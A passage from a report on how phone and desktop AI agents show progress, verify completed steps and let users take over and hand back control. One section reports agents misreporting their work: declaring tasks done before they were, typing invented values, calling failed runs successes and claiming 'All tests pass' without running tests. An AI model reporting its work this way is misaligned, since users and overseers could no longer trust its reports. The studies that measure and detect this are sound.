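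The program can't catch a wrong arrow if both nodes exist and the arrow doesn't form a loop. Such an error could badly mislead a phone user. For example, if the graph showed that the choice of café didn't depend on the address, the user might correct the address but keep a café on the wrong side of town.

Size is another obstacle. The experts' graphs had between five and just over twenty nodes, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge having no good way to collapse a graph with hundreds. A phone screen would run out of space much sooner. It may be better to hide the graph and use it to update the checklist. If the user corrects the address, the dashboard could remove the tick from the café and mark it "needs checking". Irene's task wouldn't need even a hidden graph, since her two searches don't depend on each other.

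### When the plan changes

DroidRetriever lists its searches before the run starts, while other agents revise their lists as they go. The planner in *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) moves each completed sub-goal to a separate list and reconsiders the priority of the rest. If an action fails, the planner can reorder the sub-goals, reword one, insert a new one to correct the problem, or return to an earlier strategy.

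A progress bar can fall when the agent discovers more sub-tasks, even though the agent has lost no work. If the agent has completed three of five sub-tasks, the bar shows 60%. If it then finds that it needs to do two more, the bar falls to 43%.

Such changes may be common. *BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng et al., 2026) tested a desktop agent that backs out of a path when it gets stuck, keeps the completed sub-tasks and rewrites the others. It did this in 35.8% of tasks. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model, and completed only 28.2% of the tasks, so a current agent would probably get stuck less often. But without the component that tracks and updates the plan, the success rate fell to 23.6%. Fixing the list in advance would give the user a steadier display but make the agent less successful.

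Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, offer a compromise for desktop agents. They divide the plan at time *t* into completed steps *C* and pending steps *U*:

*P*ₜ = (*C*ₜ, *U*ₜ)

A revision may change *U* but must leave the completed steps, *C*, as they are (*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ), so the user can count on finding those steps where they left them. When the user asks for a correction, PLOVER shows the old and new plans side by side, with a summary of the differences, and waits for approval. A branching history then records each version and its cause, such as a new instruction or an attempt to recover from an error.

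A phone screen hardly has room for two plans side by side, and someone who is walking won't want to approve every small revision. The dashboard could instead keep the old list, label new lines "added" with a short reason, and cross out lines the agent has dropped. Crossing out is better than deleting, which is what the model does with to-do items it no longer needs in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. If a phone dashboard copied such a list directly, the user might return to a shorter plan with no sign of what was removed.

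Keeping completed steps fixed has its own weakness. Suppose an agent ticks off "add milk to the cart" and then switches to another shop because the first one can't deliver. The history is still correct, but the cart the user will pay for has no milk in it. A dashboard for tasks that change something needs to distinguish what the agent has done from what is still true.

A list with only two states also cannot show that a sub-task has run into trouble. PLOVER marks a step as failed if the agent keeps repeating the same actions and the screen barely changes. It requires both signs because a page may stay the same while it loads, and an agent may have good reason to try a button twice. After marking a failure, it adds a recovery step and explains why. A preliminary study with six people had shown the need for this, as most of them had trouble telling whether an agent that repeated itself was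 making progress.

The agent in *Omni-Workspace* (2026), which works with collections of video, audio and text files, keeps a list of items marked "to do", "done" or "blocked". Each item has a note with the findings so far and what is missing. The list is for the agent's own use, but the format would suit a phone dashboard. Irene's second line could read "Uber Eats: blocked, login required", and she would know what to do without opening the trace.

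### When the number of sub-tasks is unknown

An agent may be well into a task before anyone can tell how large it is. If a user asks it to cancel every unused subscription, neither of them knows how many there are until the agent has found them all. DroidRetriever handles open-ended searches by setting a limit. If the user allows five reviews and the agent has read three, "3 of 5" is accurate, but it measures how much of the limit the agent has used, and the most important review might be outside that limit.

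A limit doesn't work if the user wants *all* of something. In Coati's run with the "Sold" listings, a checklist built from the first screen would have had one line, and the agent would have ticked it with five listings still to hide. For a task like this, a running count with a note of what hasn't been searched, such as "1 hidden, rest of the list not yet searched", would be more informative than a fraction, provided the agent tracks how far it has scrolled.

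The opposite problem is a checklist with a single line. Fourteen of the 22 tasks in DroidRetriever's test involve only one app, and some, such as looking up last month's ride expenses, may need no search term. The whole request is then one sub-task, and the checklist shows no progress until the run ends, even if it takes more than ten steps. A designer could divide the request into smaller parts, such as opening the account page and finding the right month, but the agent would have to guess them before seeing the app's menus and would often have to change them. Until the agent reaches the right page, the user learns more from the blue highlight than from the checklist.

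## Can the progress display be trusted?

A tick on a progress dashboard usually means that a model has judged a sub-task to be done. In Bian and colleagues' DroidRetriever, for example, an evaluator makes this judgement. Other systems rely on the acting agent's own report. A few check the state of the app, for example by looking for the file that the agent had to create. These methods differ a lot in reliability, but the tick may look the same for all of them.

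A phone's screen can suggest that a task is finished when it isn't. In one run from *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the agent had to create a note in the text editor Markor with a given filename and the text "Ignorance is bliss". It entered both but never saved the note, so the file wasn't in the phone's storage. The screenshots showed the right name and text, and at least four of the five judging methods in that part of the study accepted the run.

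In another run, the agent added songs to a play queue from a menu without ever opening the queue. The judges rejected this one because no screenshot showed the songs in place, although the agent had succeeded. If the agent reported success both times, the three sources would give these answers:

| Task | Agent's own report | Second model reading the screen | State of the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a note | Done | Done | No such file |
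| Queue some songs | Done | Not done | Songs in the queue |

### The agent's own report

The agent's report takes no extra work to get, but it is the weakest evidence. Gu and colleagues classified the failures of phone agents that work through the screen and attributed 23.7% to stopping too early. Some agents filled in a dialog box and declared the task complete before tapping "OK". In another 11.8% of failures, the agent opened a picture containing the information it had to copy, left before the picture had fully appeared, and typed invented values. A user who asked for expenses from a receipt would then see a finished list of believable but invented amounts.

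Desktop agents also report failed tasks as successes. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system that divides a task among several agents, each on its own desktop. It failed 125 of 233 tasks and reported 111 of those failures as successes. Most of the 111 began with an uncaught ordinary error, such as a misread value or a badly divided task. In one case, four agents edited spreadsheets and all reported success, so the planner answered "Done". The saved files were wrong, but a dashboard based on those reports would have marked all four agents as successful.

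Asking the agent to recheck its work may not help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent to re-verify a feature item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were in place, but the developer's next message contained a database error.

An agent can even ignore evidence it has just collected. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) studied agents that work through software tools and found false completion reports in 21 of 56 trials. In six of the 21, the agent looked for the result, found nothing and reported success anyway. In five others, the result appeared only after the 30-second deadline. Accepting a report only if the result was there at that moment would have cut the false completions from 21 to one.

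Agents may also fail to report at all. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested whether language-model agents could state their current stage throughout a task. In one of its two settings, most failures were cases where the agent left out the report or called a tool instead, while in the other the main problem was wrong values. A display that relied on such reports could freeze even when the run was going well.

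### Abandoned plans and self-written reports

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of an agent's work its final report covers. They studied only coding agents, using 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its final report. The logs contained 355,942 actions.

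On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. The figure is low partly because the median report made four claims, while the median session had 59 actions. But a language model given only the report scored just 0.20 at reconstructing the types of action, where 1 would be a perfect match. Reports were nearly as incomplete in sessions that went well as in those where the developer later changed the agent's code.

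Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps in the 2,646 sessions where the plan could be compared with the log, so a checklist copied from the plan may contain steps that the agent never takes. Straying from the plan isn't necessarily bad, since developers were no more likely to correct the work of agents that strayed further. Some agents kept a task list and also described their plans in prose, and the two agreed poorly, so a checklist may not match what the agent is about to do either.

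Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift back towards the plan. They reduced each record to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

repair = (share of the report that fits the plan) − (share of the report that fits the log)

A positive repair value means that the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did. The median over 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports weren't generally closer to the plan. However, repair rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

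Part of that correlation follows from how repair is defined. Repair can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the agent carried out every planned step in order, any part of the report that fits the plan must also fit the log. The result is therefore weaker evidence of drift than the correlation suggests.

The individual cases are more convincing. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files. Another reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge code, when it had only read existing material. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome that no action in the log verifies. On a phone, that would flag "order placed" if the agent had never opened a confirmation page.

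Even when an agent has taken the action it reports, the task may not be done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". It had uploaded them to the wrong place, so the pull request it was supposed to update didn't change. A phone agent that sent the right message to the wrong person would leave an equally reassuring log.

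### A second model reading the screen

A second model can catch some of these errors because it doesn't have to accept the agent's account. Wang and colleagues tested this on 931 phone runs in 59 apps. They combined six judging methods with five models and compared the verdicts with human labels. The judges were wrong on 9% to 24% of runs.

One of the best methods in the comparison simply gave GPT-5-mini the request, the actions and up to 48 screenshots. Based on Wang and colleagues' figures, it accepted about 14% of the failed runs and rejected about 5% of the successful ones. When it had only the final screenshot, its accuracy fell from 91% to 84%. The comparison used 2025 models, so current ones would probably do better.

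Showing the judge's confidence beside each tick wouldn't have helped. When Wang and colleagues asked for a confidence rating, the models chose "high" for at least 95% of their verdicts.

Whether a step gets a tick depends heavily on what the judge is told to accept. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a test of phone agents, lets its judge infer that an action succeeded if the sequence of actions makes sense. Under that rule, Coati's taps on the unresponsive camera shutter could get a tick. The instructions in *From Interaction to Capability* (2026) are stricter: "A draft, an attempt, or disappearance of a form alone is not confirmation." Under these instructions, the unsaved note would not get a tick, but the song queue might not get one either.

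Wang and colleagues measured a similar trade-off by having the six methods, all using GPT-5-mini, vote on each run. When approval required three votes, 10% of the approved runs were failures. Requiring five votes lowered this to 5%, but the methods then missed a third of the successful runs.

A dashboard needs verdicts on sub-tasks, which are harder to find evidence for. *WindowsWorld* (2026) checked a judge on 518 intermediate points in desktop tasks and found that it agreed strongly with people (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), though it made mistakes when another window hid the result. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that judges agree with people less about how an agent worked than about whether it succeeded. A tick for "compared prices in three shops" depends on judging how the agent worked.

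The best results come from desktops. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), where agents used both the screen and the command line, people reviewed 480 runs that a second model had accepted, and rated 475 as complete successes and five as partial. So a second model can be a very good judge, but the phone results don't yet justify the same confidence.

In Coati, by Ying and colleagues, when the agent reports that it has finished, a second, fast model checks the values in the request against the current screen and the last result screen from every other app the agent had used. If the model rejects the claim, the agent receives the reason and resumes work. If the check isn't available, the run ends as "unverified" rather than successful. A dashboard could do the same for each sub-task.

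### A task record written for the agent

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-State Representation for Long-Horizon Mobile GUI Agents*, describe a record that looks almost like a ready-made dashboard. They built it to help phone agents, which in the paper's setup receive only the last three screenshots and a growing text history. On long runs, such agents can lose track of part of the request, get their progress wrong or repeat a tap because the screen was slow to change.

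The record has a summary of the request and the progress so far, a progress tracker, and a note on whether the last action worked and what to do next. The tracker has four fields. For a request to move a dentist's appointment to Friday and tell Sam, they might read:

| Field | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Task decomposition | Find the appointment; move it to Friday; message Sam |
| Completed milestones | Appointment found |
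| Current subgoal | Change the date |
| Remaining requirements | Save the new date; message Sam |

After each action, a language model called the updater rewrites the whole record:

*S*ₜ = *U*(*I*, *S*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

Here *I* is the user's request, *S*ₜ₋₁ is the previous record, and *r*ₜ₋₁ is the agent's last reasoning and action. The screenshots *o*ₜ₋₁ and *o*ₜ show the screen before and after the action. The updater compares them, marks the action as effective, ineffective or uncertain, carries over completed milestones and revises the rest. The new record then goes into the agent's next prompt.

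Zheng and colleagues compared the same agents with and without the record:

| Test | Qwen3.5-Plus | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileWorld | 43.0% → 55.0% | 49.0% → 58.0% |
| AndroidWorld | 61.2% → 57.8% | 51.7% → 55.2% |
| MemGUI-Bench | 26.6% → 28.9% | 42.2% → 43.0% |
| VenusBench-Mobile | 15.3% → 20.3% | 22.0% → 26.3% |

The gains were largest on MobileWorld's long tasks across several apps. Removing only the tracker reduced Qwen's score there from 55% to 49%. The changes on AndroidWorld were only four tasks out of 116 in either direction, so they may be noise. The record can also do harm. In one run, the updater divided the task too finely, and the agent inspected items one by one until it ran out of steps.

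These results show that the record helps agents finish tasks, not that its entries are correct. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how often the updater wrongly marked a milestone as complete, though they warn that such errors can mislead the agent for the rest of the run. The agent also sees the current screen and may notice a contradiction, but a person checking the tracker during a background run would see only the record.

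The updater is also not independent of the agent. In the tests, it used the same underlying model and received the agent's reasoning along with the screenshots. Its instructions are to preserve verified progress, so a false milestone can remain on the list. It can also rewrite the list of sub-tasks after every action.

A version for people would need a more stable list, but the "uncertain" verdict is worth keeping. "Tried to save, not yet confirmed" is more useful to someone deciding whether to open the app than a tick or an empty box.

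### Checking the state instead of the steps

A state check examines only the result of the agent's steps. The desktop benchmark *LegacyWorld* (2026) compares a dental clinic's patient records before and after a run. The run passes only if the intended fields changed and no others did, so the check also catches damage that the agent didn't mention.

Such checks are very reliable on test phones. The ones built into AndroidWorld agreed with Wang and colleagues' human labels on 94.6% of runs, and people judged only 1.4% of the runs that the checks passed to be failures. But somebody has to write a check for each task. Android also keeps apps from reading each other's private data, so an agent installed as an ordinary app can't open a shop app's database. It usually has to read the order history on the screen instead.

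Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, base a whole interface on this approach. Their example is a project briefing that has to move by one day. The calendar entry and the team announcement must change, while a flight booking must not. Their system, TaskVM, displays three kinds of information beside the live app:

- **Desired** values are what the user wants, such as the new date.
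- **Preserved** values are what the agent must leave alone, such as the flight.
- **Observed** values are what the app currently shows.

The task is complete only if the observed values match both the desired and the preserved ones. If the user edits the desired date, the observed date stays the same until the agent updates the app and a separate verifier detects the change in a new screenshot. The verifier also checks for evidence that the agent made the change, so a value that was already correct doesn't count as work done.

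TaskVM uses its history of completed actions to support recovery. It can undo *reversible* actions, such as clearing a draft. It can only counteract the effects of *compensatable* actions, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken message. It marks *irreversible* actions, such as a completed payment, as locked. Before a rollback, the user sees which effects TaskVM can undo and which will remain.

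The verifier still relies on what the screen shows, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a booking page may show a new date without proving that the airline has processed a refund. The verifier uses separate prompts and doesn't see the agent's reasoning, but in the tests the agent and verifier both used GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could misread a screen in the same way.

In a test of 36 tasks in simulated office, social and content apps, TaskVM met every requirement in 21 tasks, compared with 18 for a plain computer-use agent and 17 for an agent that planned first. TaskVM passed six tasks that the plain agent failed and failed three that it passed, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the systems passed any of the three tasks built around an irreversible action. TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that tested rollback. The other two agents had no rollback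 function and never did.

Yang and colleagues also had 37 people supervise recorded runs with TaskVM and with a chat interface. Participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM, and two did with chat. However, participants' own corrections achieved the required result in 18 of 35 scored attempts with each interface. Fourteen participants later returned to try TaskVM with a live agent and their own tasks, but there was no comparison group, and most of them had already found TaskVM easier than chat.

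This is reasonable evidence that people like being able to see and restore the state of a task. It is much weaker evidence that TaskVM makes runs more reliable. None of the evidence comes from people using agents on their own phones.

### When is a check worth its cost?

TaskVM took about nine minutes per task, compared with four for the plain agent. Verification accounts for only part of the extra time, because TaskVM also builds and updates its interface. Zheng and colleagues' record requires one more model call per step, or about 27 more on an average MobileWorld run. A single check at the end is much faster. Wang and colleagues' simple judge took a median of eight seconds with GPT-5-mini.

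A rough rule is to check when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the agent's claim of success is false, *d* is the share of false claims that the check detects, *H* is the harm from a false tick and *c* is the cost of checking. At Coati's 5.4% rate of false completions on AndroidWorld, an eight-second check that caught 86% of them would save time whenever a false tick cost the user more than about three minutes. At FinalRun's 14.5%, the threshold would be just over one minute. The real thresholds are probably higher, at least for Coati, because its remaining errors have already passed one check.

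The harm from a wrong tick depends on what the user does next. Wrongly ticking "dark mode on" wastes a few seconds, but wrongly ticking "appointment moved" could lead to a missed appointment, especially if the tick makes the user more confident and less likely to look. Checks can cause harm too, because an agent that wrongly concludes an order failed may place it again. If a check indicates that a purchase failed, the agent should therefore look in the order history before retrying.

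Errors accumulate across ticks as they do across steps. If nine independent ticks are each 95% reliable, there is only a 63% chance that all of them are right. But verifying every tick equally carefully would slow the run down, mostly for sub-tasks that hardly matter. It makes more sense to carefully verify payments, messages, bookings and deletions, and to label the other ticks by their source, such as "reported by the agent" or "seen on screen". The user could then open the app to check the one unconfirmed item that matters.

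## How does a user take over and hand control back?

A user who opens the app and finds a mistake needs a way to correct it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes an interruption, which only pauses or stops the agent, from a takeover, which also lets the user act.

When a user notices a problem, they pause the agent, act on the phone themselves, and then return control to the agent, which is called a hand-back. The agent then reads the screen again. Without a hand-back, the user would have to finish the task themselves. Pausing and handing back can take one tap each. The main difficulties are noticing the problem and getting the agent to interpret the screen correctly after the hand-back.

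### One takeover from start to finish

DroidRetriever has a small floating widget for takeovers, which the user can drag out of the way. Normally it shows only the button for intervening. Tapping that button reveals three others.

| Button | What it does | When a user might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | Pauses the agent and gives the user control | The agent is about to open the wrong page |
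| Return to automatic | Lets the agent continue | The user has corrected the problem |
| Take a screenshot | Saves the current page for the final report | The user has found something the agent missed |
| End the run | Stops the search and writes the report from the pages saved so far | The user has seen enough |

One error in Bian and colleagues' tests was that the agent searched for a term the app had suggested instead of the one the user wanted. If this happened in Irene's search for cookies, she could correct it as follows:

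1. Along with the purple rectangle over its next target, DroidRetriever shows a line of text that describes the action. Irene sees that the agent is about to search for "pizza".
2. She taps the button for intervening, and the agent pauses.
3. She clears the search box, types "Crumbl" and starts the search herself.
4. She taps the button for returning to automatic mode.
5. The agent reads the page of results, works out how far the sub-task has got, and chooses its next action.

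The preview only helps if Irene is looking at the phone. If she is getting coffee, she may not notice the error until she opens the dashboard. By then, the agent may have opened the pages of several pizza restaurants, and she has to return to the search box before she can correct the error.

The screenshot button lets the user contribute a page without explaining it. DroidRetriever scrolls through the page and saves it like the pages it finds itself, so the report can cite it. This suits how most of the people Bian and colleagues interviewed said they deal with gaps in a report. Of the 13 people, 12 preferred to look for the missing information themselves or give the agent a source they had found, while one kept asking the agent to improve its answer.

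DroidRetriever works on the visible screen, so the user can take over immediately. With a background agent such as Gemini, the user first has to open the live view.

### What the agent has to work out afterwards

DroidRetriever doesn't record takeovers because many happen on login and payment pages, where a recording could contain passwords or card numbers. The system could leave out only the sensitive fields, but it would then have to recognise every one.

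The orange border that marks a takeover in the trace shows which parts of the run were not the agent's work, although it looks the same whether the user typed a password or changed ten filters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, uses the example of a robot washing a cup to explain why it matters to record who was in control. A human operator might stop the robot from dropping the cup, move the cup to a better position, or finish the wash. Without that record, the robot's failure may look like a success.

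The same could happen on a phone. If Irene corrected the search and the trace didn't record her correction, she might later conclude that the agent handles Uber Eats well and check it less carefully. Developers who used such runs to evaluate the agent would also overestimate it.

*Physical AI* recommends keeping the robot's proposed movement separate from the one that was carried out. A phone agent could similarly save the action that the user stopped, such as "planned to search for pizza". That would explain the takeover without recording anything the user typed.

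After the user hands control back, DroidRetriever's navigator works as usual from the new screen and the list of previous actions. Its instructions include a warning that some of the work may already be done. It has to infer from this information what the user changed and what remains to be done.

The agent can easily infer some changes from the screen, such as a search for "Crumbl" when the results page is open. But if Irene also filtered for shops that are open now, and the filter isn't visible on the page she leaves open, the agent may not detect it. It could then reopen the search page and lose the filter.

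The instructions for the evaluator, which judges whether a sub-task is complete, may cause another problem. For tasks about specific content, the evaluator can accept the sub-task only if someone has tapped the article's title. If the user opens the right article during a takeover, that tap isn't in the record. The evaluator could then reject the correct page and send the agent back to open it again. Bian and colleagues don't report how often the agent misunderstood the situation after a hand-back, so it isn't clear how common such problems are.

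When handing back control, Irene could leave the agent a short note, such as "keep this filter", or choose from a few options, such as "I logged in" and "I finished this step". The agent would learn what it needs to know without watching her.

### How often people step in

The best data on interventions with a phone agent come from DroidRetriever's second study, in which 22 experienced smartphone users aged 21 to 34 could check on the agent and intervene whenever they liked. The study used the same 22 tasks as the test of how the agent plans its searches.

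Users intervened in 33.1% of tasks. In those tasks, they intervened 1.84 times and took 2.57 corrective steps on average. That is about 1.4 steps per intervention, so most corrections were very short. On average, 17.9% of a task's steps involved the user.

| Reason for intervening | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | 62.5% | The agent mishandled a pop-up |
| Lack of trust | 12.5% | The agent opened the same result twice but could have recovered |
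| Cutting redundant work | 10.4% | The agent wanted to keep exploring after the user had enough |
| Other | 14.6% | A CAPTCHA or a network failure |

These percentages could come from as few as 48 cases. If so, only five were about redundant work. The order of the three smaller categories could easily be different in another study.

Interventions to stop redundant work took the most user time, even though the user only had to end the run. Bian and colleagues attribute this to the time users needed to recognise that the work was redundant. Interventions to correct errors took the second most. Users could dismiss a pop-up quickly, but correcting a search for the wrong term took several actions.

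In a separate test without any help, the agent navigated successfully in 17 of the 22 tasks (77%). Two of the five failures were on pages deep in an app's menus. In two others, the agent chose the wrong reading mode. In the last, it stopped at a page that didn't show a discount, so the price could have been wrong.

In one test, 23% of tasks failed without help, and in the other, users intervened in 33% of tasks. If the failure rate was the same in both tests, at least 10% of all tasks involved an intervention in a run that would have succeeded anyway. That would be about three in ten of the tasks with interventions, and more if users missed some of the failures.

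However, the evidence for this gap is weak. With only 22 tasks, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 90%, so there may be no gap. The two figures also come from different runs. In addition, a run may reach the right page only after a long detour that a user would reasonably want to cut short.

Bian and colleagues attributed 12.5% of interventions to a lack of trust, judging that the agent could have recovered by itself. But a user who sees the agent open the same page twice can't know that it will recover. When the agent is searching for information, an unnecessary correction takes only a few taps, so it makes sense to intervene when in doubt.

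### Who hands control back

People intervened at a similar rate in a study of a browser agent. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 tasks with a Chrome extension. On the ten tasks that everyone did, users took an average of 1.6 of 8.7 steps and were in control for 24 of 117 seconds. On tasks they chose themselves, they took an average of 0.9 of 7 steps.

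The extension highlighted each proposed action for approval, so participants watched it much more closely than someone who leaves a phone agent running would. The extension also used GPT-4o, so a current agent would probably need fewer corrections.

Participants intervened for other reasons besides errors. Some realised what they wanted only when they saw the agent choosing something else, such as a brand of toothpaste they didn't want. A better agent wouldn't remove the need for these interventions, because the user hadn't stated the preference. Others took over as a precaution, especially in tasks that had gone wrong before.

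Huq and colleagues also measured whether people returned control:

hand-back rate = (interventions after which the agent acted again) ÷ (all interventions)

They used this rate, together with how often, how much and how late people intervened, to sort participants into four groups:

- *Hands-off* users almost never intervened.
- *Collaborative* users made brief corrections fairly early and consistently returned control.
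- *Hands-on* users intervened often and regularly alternated with the agent.
- *Takeover* users intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves.

The researchers set the number of groups at four and had only 20 people to sort, so the groups are better read as descriptions of behaviour than as fixed types of user. A low hand-back rate doesn't necessarily mean distrust, because someone who corrects the last field of a form and taps "Search" may have nothing left to hand back. An agent that is waiting after a takeover should therefore check whether the user has already finished the task, and should make ending the run as easy as resuming it.

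### Correcting the plan instead of the app

A user who operates the app corrects the current screen but doesn't tell the agent how to change its later steps. PLOVER, which Venkatesan and colleagues presented in July 2026, lets the user correct a desktop agent's plan by editing the steps, typing an instruction or drawing on a screenshot.

For example, an agent may have opened the wrong one of two similar drop-down menus. The correction then works like this:

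1. The user circles the right menu on the screenshot and can add a few words.
2. PLOVER calculates the smallest rectangle that contains all the marks and sends it to the planner with the screenshot.
3. The planner proposes the smallest change that fits. This may affect one step, a short sequence or everything that remains.
4. The user approves the change.
5. The agent continues from the current screen.

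Keeping the completed steps fixed avoids a common problem with corrections in a chat, where the agent may respond to a small complaint by replanning the whole task and repeating finished work.

Venkatesan and colleagues tested PLOVER on 38 desktop and browser tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in an earlier evaluation. Working alone, PLOVER's agent completed 12 tasks, partly completed ten and failed 16. The first author then repeated the 26 tasks it had not fully completed, intervening where necessary.

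| Type of task | Unsuccessful without help | Improved with help | Fully successful with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Spreadsheet | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Word processor | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Several apps | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| **Total** | **26** | **23** | **17** |

The tasks needed 2.04 interventions on average. Typed guidance generally took less than 15 seconds, plan edits less than 20 and drawings less than 30.

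These results show that a small amount of expert help can rescue many failed runs, but they don't show that ordinary users could do the same. The first author knew the system well, and Venkatesan and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. They also didn't repeat the 26 tasks without help for comparison. A few of those might have succeeded on another attempt without help, since 12 of the 38 tasks did so this time despite having failed in the earlier evaluation.

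Corrections worked best when the error was confined to one place. In two of the three tasks that still failed, the agent had started with a bad plan and then drifted further from the goal, and no single correction could fix all the resulting problems. This is a reason for phone users to check the plan at the start of a run, when a wrong app or a missing step is still easy to correct.

Yang and colleagues criticise plan editing for another reason. A plan describes what the agent will do next but has no place for what it must leave alone. If a user changes a step to "move the meeting to Friday", the plan doesn't specify that the agent should keep the room booking and the attendees' notes. The preserved values in TaskVM fill this gap, but someone has to think of them in advance.

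### Taps, words or plan edits?

Most of the 13 people interviewed about DroidRetriever preferred to take over by operating the phone themselves. One said doing so "avoids having to formulate instructions and negotiate with the agent". Another compared it to freeing a robot vacuum from a corner, since a small push was usually enough.

This is the only direct evidence about phones, and it comes from a small group of participants. The alternative they tried, Claude Computer Use with the phone's screen mirrored on a desktop computer, was also rather awkward, and several found its stream of chat messages hard to follow. They might have liked spoken corrections better in an interface designed for a phone.

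The studies of other agents suggest that the best method depends on the error. All six participants in PLOVER's preliminary study found drawing on a screenshot more precise than words for pointing to a place on the screen. But several were unsure how their drawings would affect the plan, and one expected to type most corrections. Another wanted to take over manually because the agent was slow. In the repair study, typed guidance helped rescue 11 tasks and was enough by itself in five of them. Drawings helped rescue nine and were enough by themselves in three.

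Intervening by editing values isn't necessarily quicker than typing in a chat. When Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM, which has editable values, with a chat, the median intervention took 85 seconds with TaskVM and 66 seconds with the chat, though the difference could easily be chance. Participants still rated their ability to stop and redirect the agent higher with TaskVM (5.68 out of 7) than with the chat (4.43).

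| Method | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the app | Pop-ups, wrong pages, logins | The agent sees only the result |
| Speaking or typing | New wishes and limits that apply to later steps | "The second one" may be ambiguous |
| Drawing on the screen | Choosing between similar items | The right item has to be visible |
| Editing the plan | Missing, unnecessary or badly ordered steps | The user has to read the plan |

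A phone agent should probably let users correct the screen directly and give spoken instructions as standard. If the agent is searching for pizza for Irene, she can correct the search box faster than she can describe the problem. If she decides she only wants shops within walking distance, saying so once is easier than setting a filter in every app. Speech also helps people who can't easily use the screen. Plan editing is harder to fit on a phone, but a user could still cross out a step on a checklist.

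### When the user and the agent act at once

Takeovers can fail if the agent doesn't pause completely. In DroidRetriever's second study, participants also used Mobile-Agent-v2, an older phone agent that gave them no effective way to intervene. Users and the agent ended up in conflict over control of the phone.

Such conflicts can occur when the user moves the target after the agent reads the screen but before it taps. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that DroidRetriever has a similar weakness when an advertisement appears between the screenshot and the tap.

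A pause button doesn't solve this by itself. The model may already be working on its answer when the user presses pause, and the answer may arrive after the user has changed the screen. TaskVM handles late answers by numbering the versions of a task, which Yang and colleagues call epochs. It carries out an action only if

*e*(action) = *e*(current)

Here *e* is the epoch number. Suppose the agent starts planning a tap in epoch 4. The user pauses the agent and changes the quantity from one to two, which starts epoch 5. When the tap from epoch 4 arrives, TaskVM discards it, and the agent has to choose again. In a phone takeover, handing control back should also start a new epoch, even if the user hasn't edited the task, because the agent's last screenshot is probably out of date.

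Stopping the agent can't recall a tap that the system has already sent, so designers have to decide what happens to an action in progress. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* raises the choice between aborting immediately and finishing the current step. TaskVM stops at the end of a step, and pause and stop commands worked in all 36 of its test runs. Finishing the step is reasonable when the agent is typing an address, since half an address is useless, but it is a bad rule when the step is a tap on "Pay" that the system could still cancel.

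The user may also be reacting to old information. The dashboard is two seconds behind, and the user then needs time to read it and find the button. Someone who tries to stop a message after seeing it on the dashboard may well be too late.

### When the plan is out of date

Even after a clean pause, the agent may resume with an outdated plan. PLOVER lets the user operate the computer directly, but it doesn't yet add what the user did to the plan. If a phone agent worked this way and the user put milk in the cart during a takeover, the plan would still include "add milk", and the agent might buy a second carton.

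The reverse can happen if the user takes something out. Someone who removes the milk because there is some at home has changed the goal, but the agent may mistake the missing milk for an unfinished step and put it back. The user, who has just dealt with the problem, would have little reason to check again.

Reading the screen again helps with the first problem if the agent looks at the cart, but it doesn't solve the second, because an empty cart doesn't show why it is empty. When someone else edits the same information during a run, such as a colleague changing a shared document, TaskVM shows the user the conflicting values and asks which to keep. A phone agent could do the same after a takeover: "There's no milk in the cart now. Leave it out?" It would need to ask only when the user's changes conflict with the remaining steps.

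### When it is too late to undo

When users take over, they get the phone in its current state, including any changes the agent has already made. If the agent has sent a message to the wrong person, the recipient may already have read it. DroidRetriever has no button for undoing earlier actions. That lack matters little for an agent that mostly reads pages, though one of the mobile-agent professionals interviewed wanted a rollback function.

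People use rollback when they have it. In Yang and colleagues' study, the 11 people who tried TaskVM's rollback used it 17 times, including 13 times in tasks that didn't ask them to undo anything. But rollback is hard to build. TaskVM passed 17 of 18 difficult tests during development, and the one it failed was a rollback, because of a timing conflict between a signing window and the tap to confirm it. Yang and colleagues haven't yet fixed this conflict.

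The user has to take control before an action that can't be undone. Many of the people interviewed about DroidRetriever wanted to send messages and transfer money themselves, or to confirm each step, because mistakes would be hard to fix. But a user who has left the agent running won't know when it reaches such a step unless the agent stops and tells them.

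## When should the agent stop and ask for the user?

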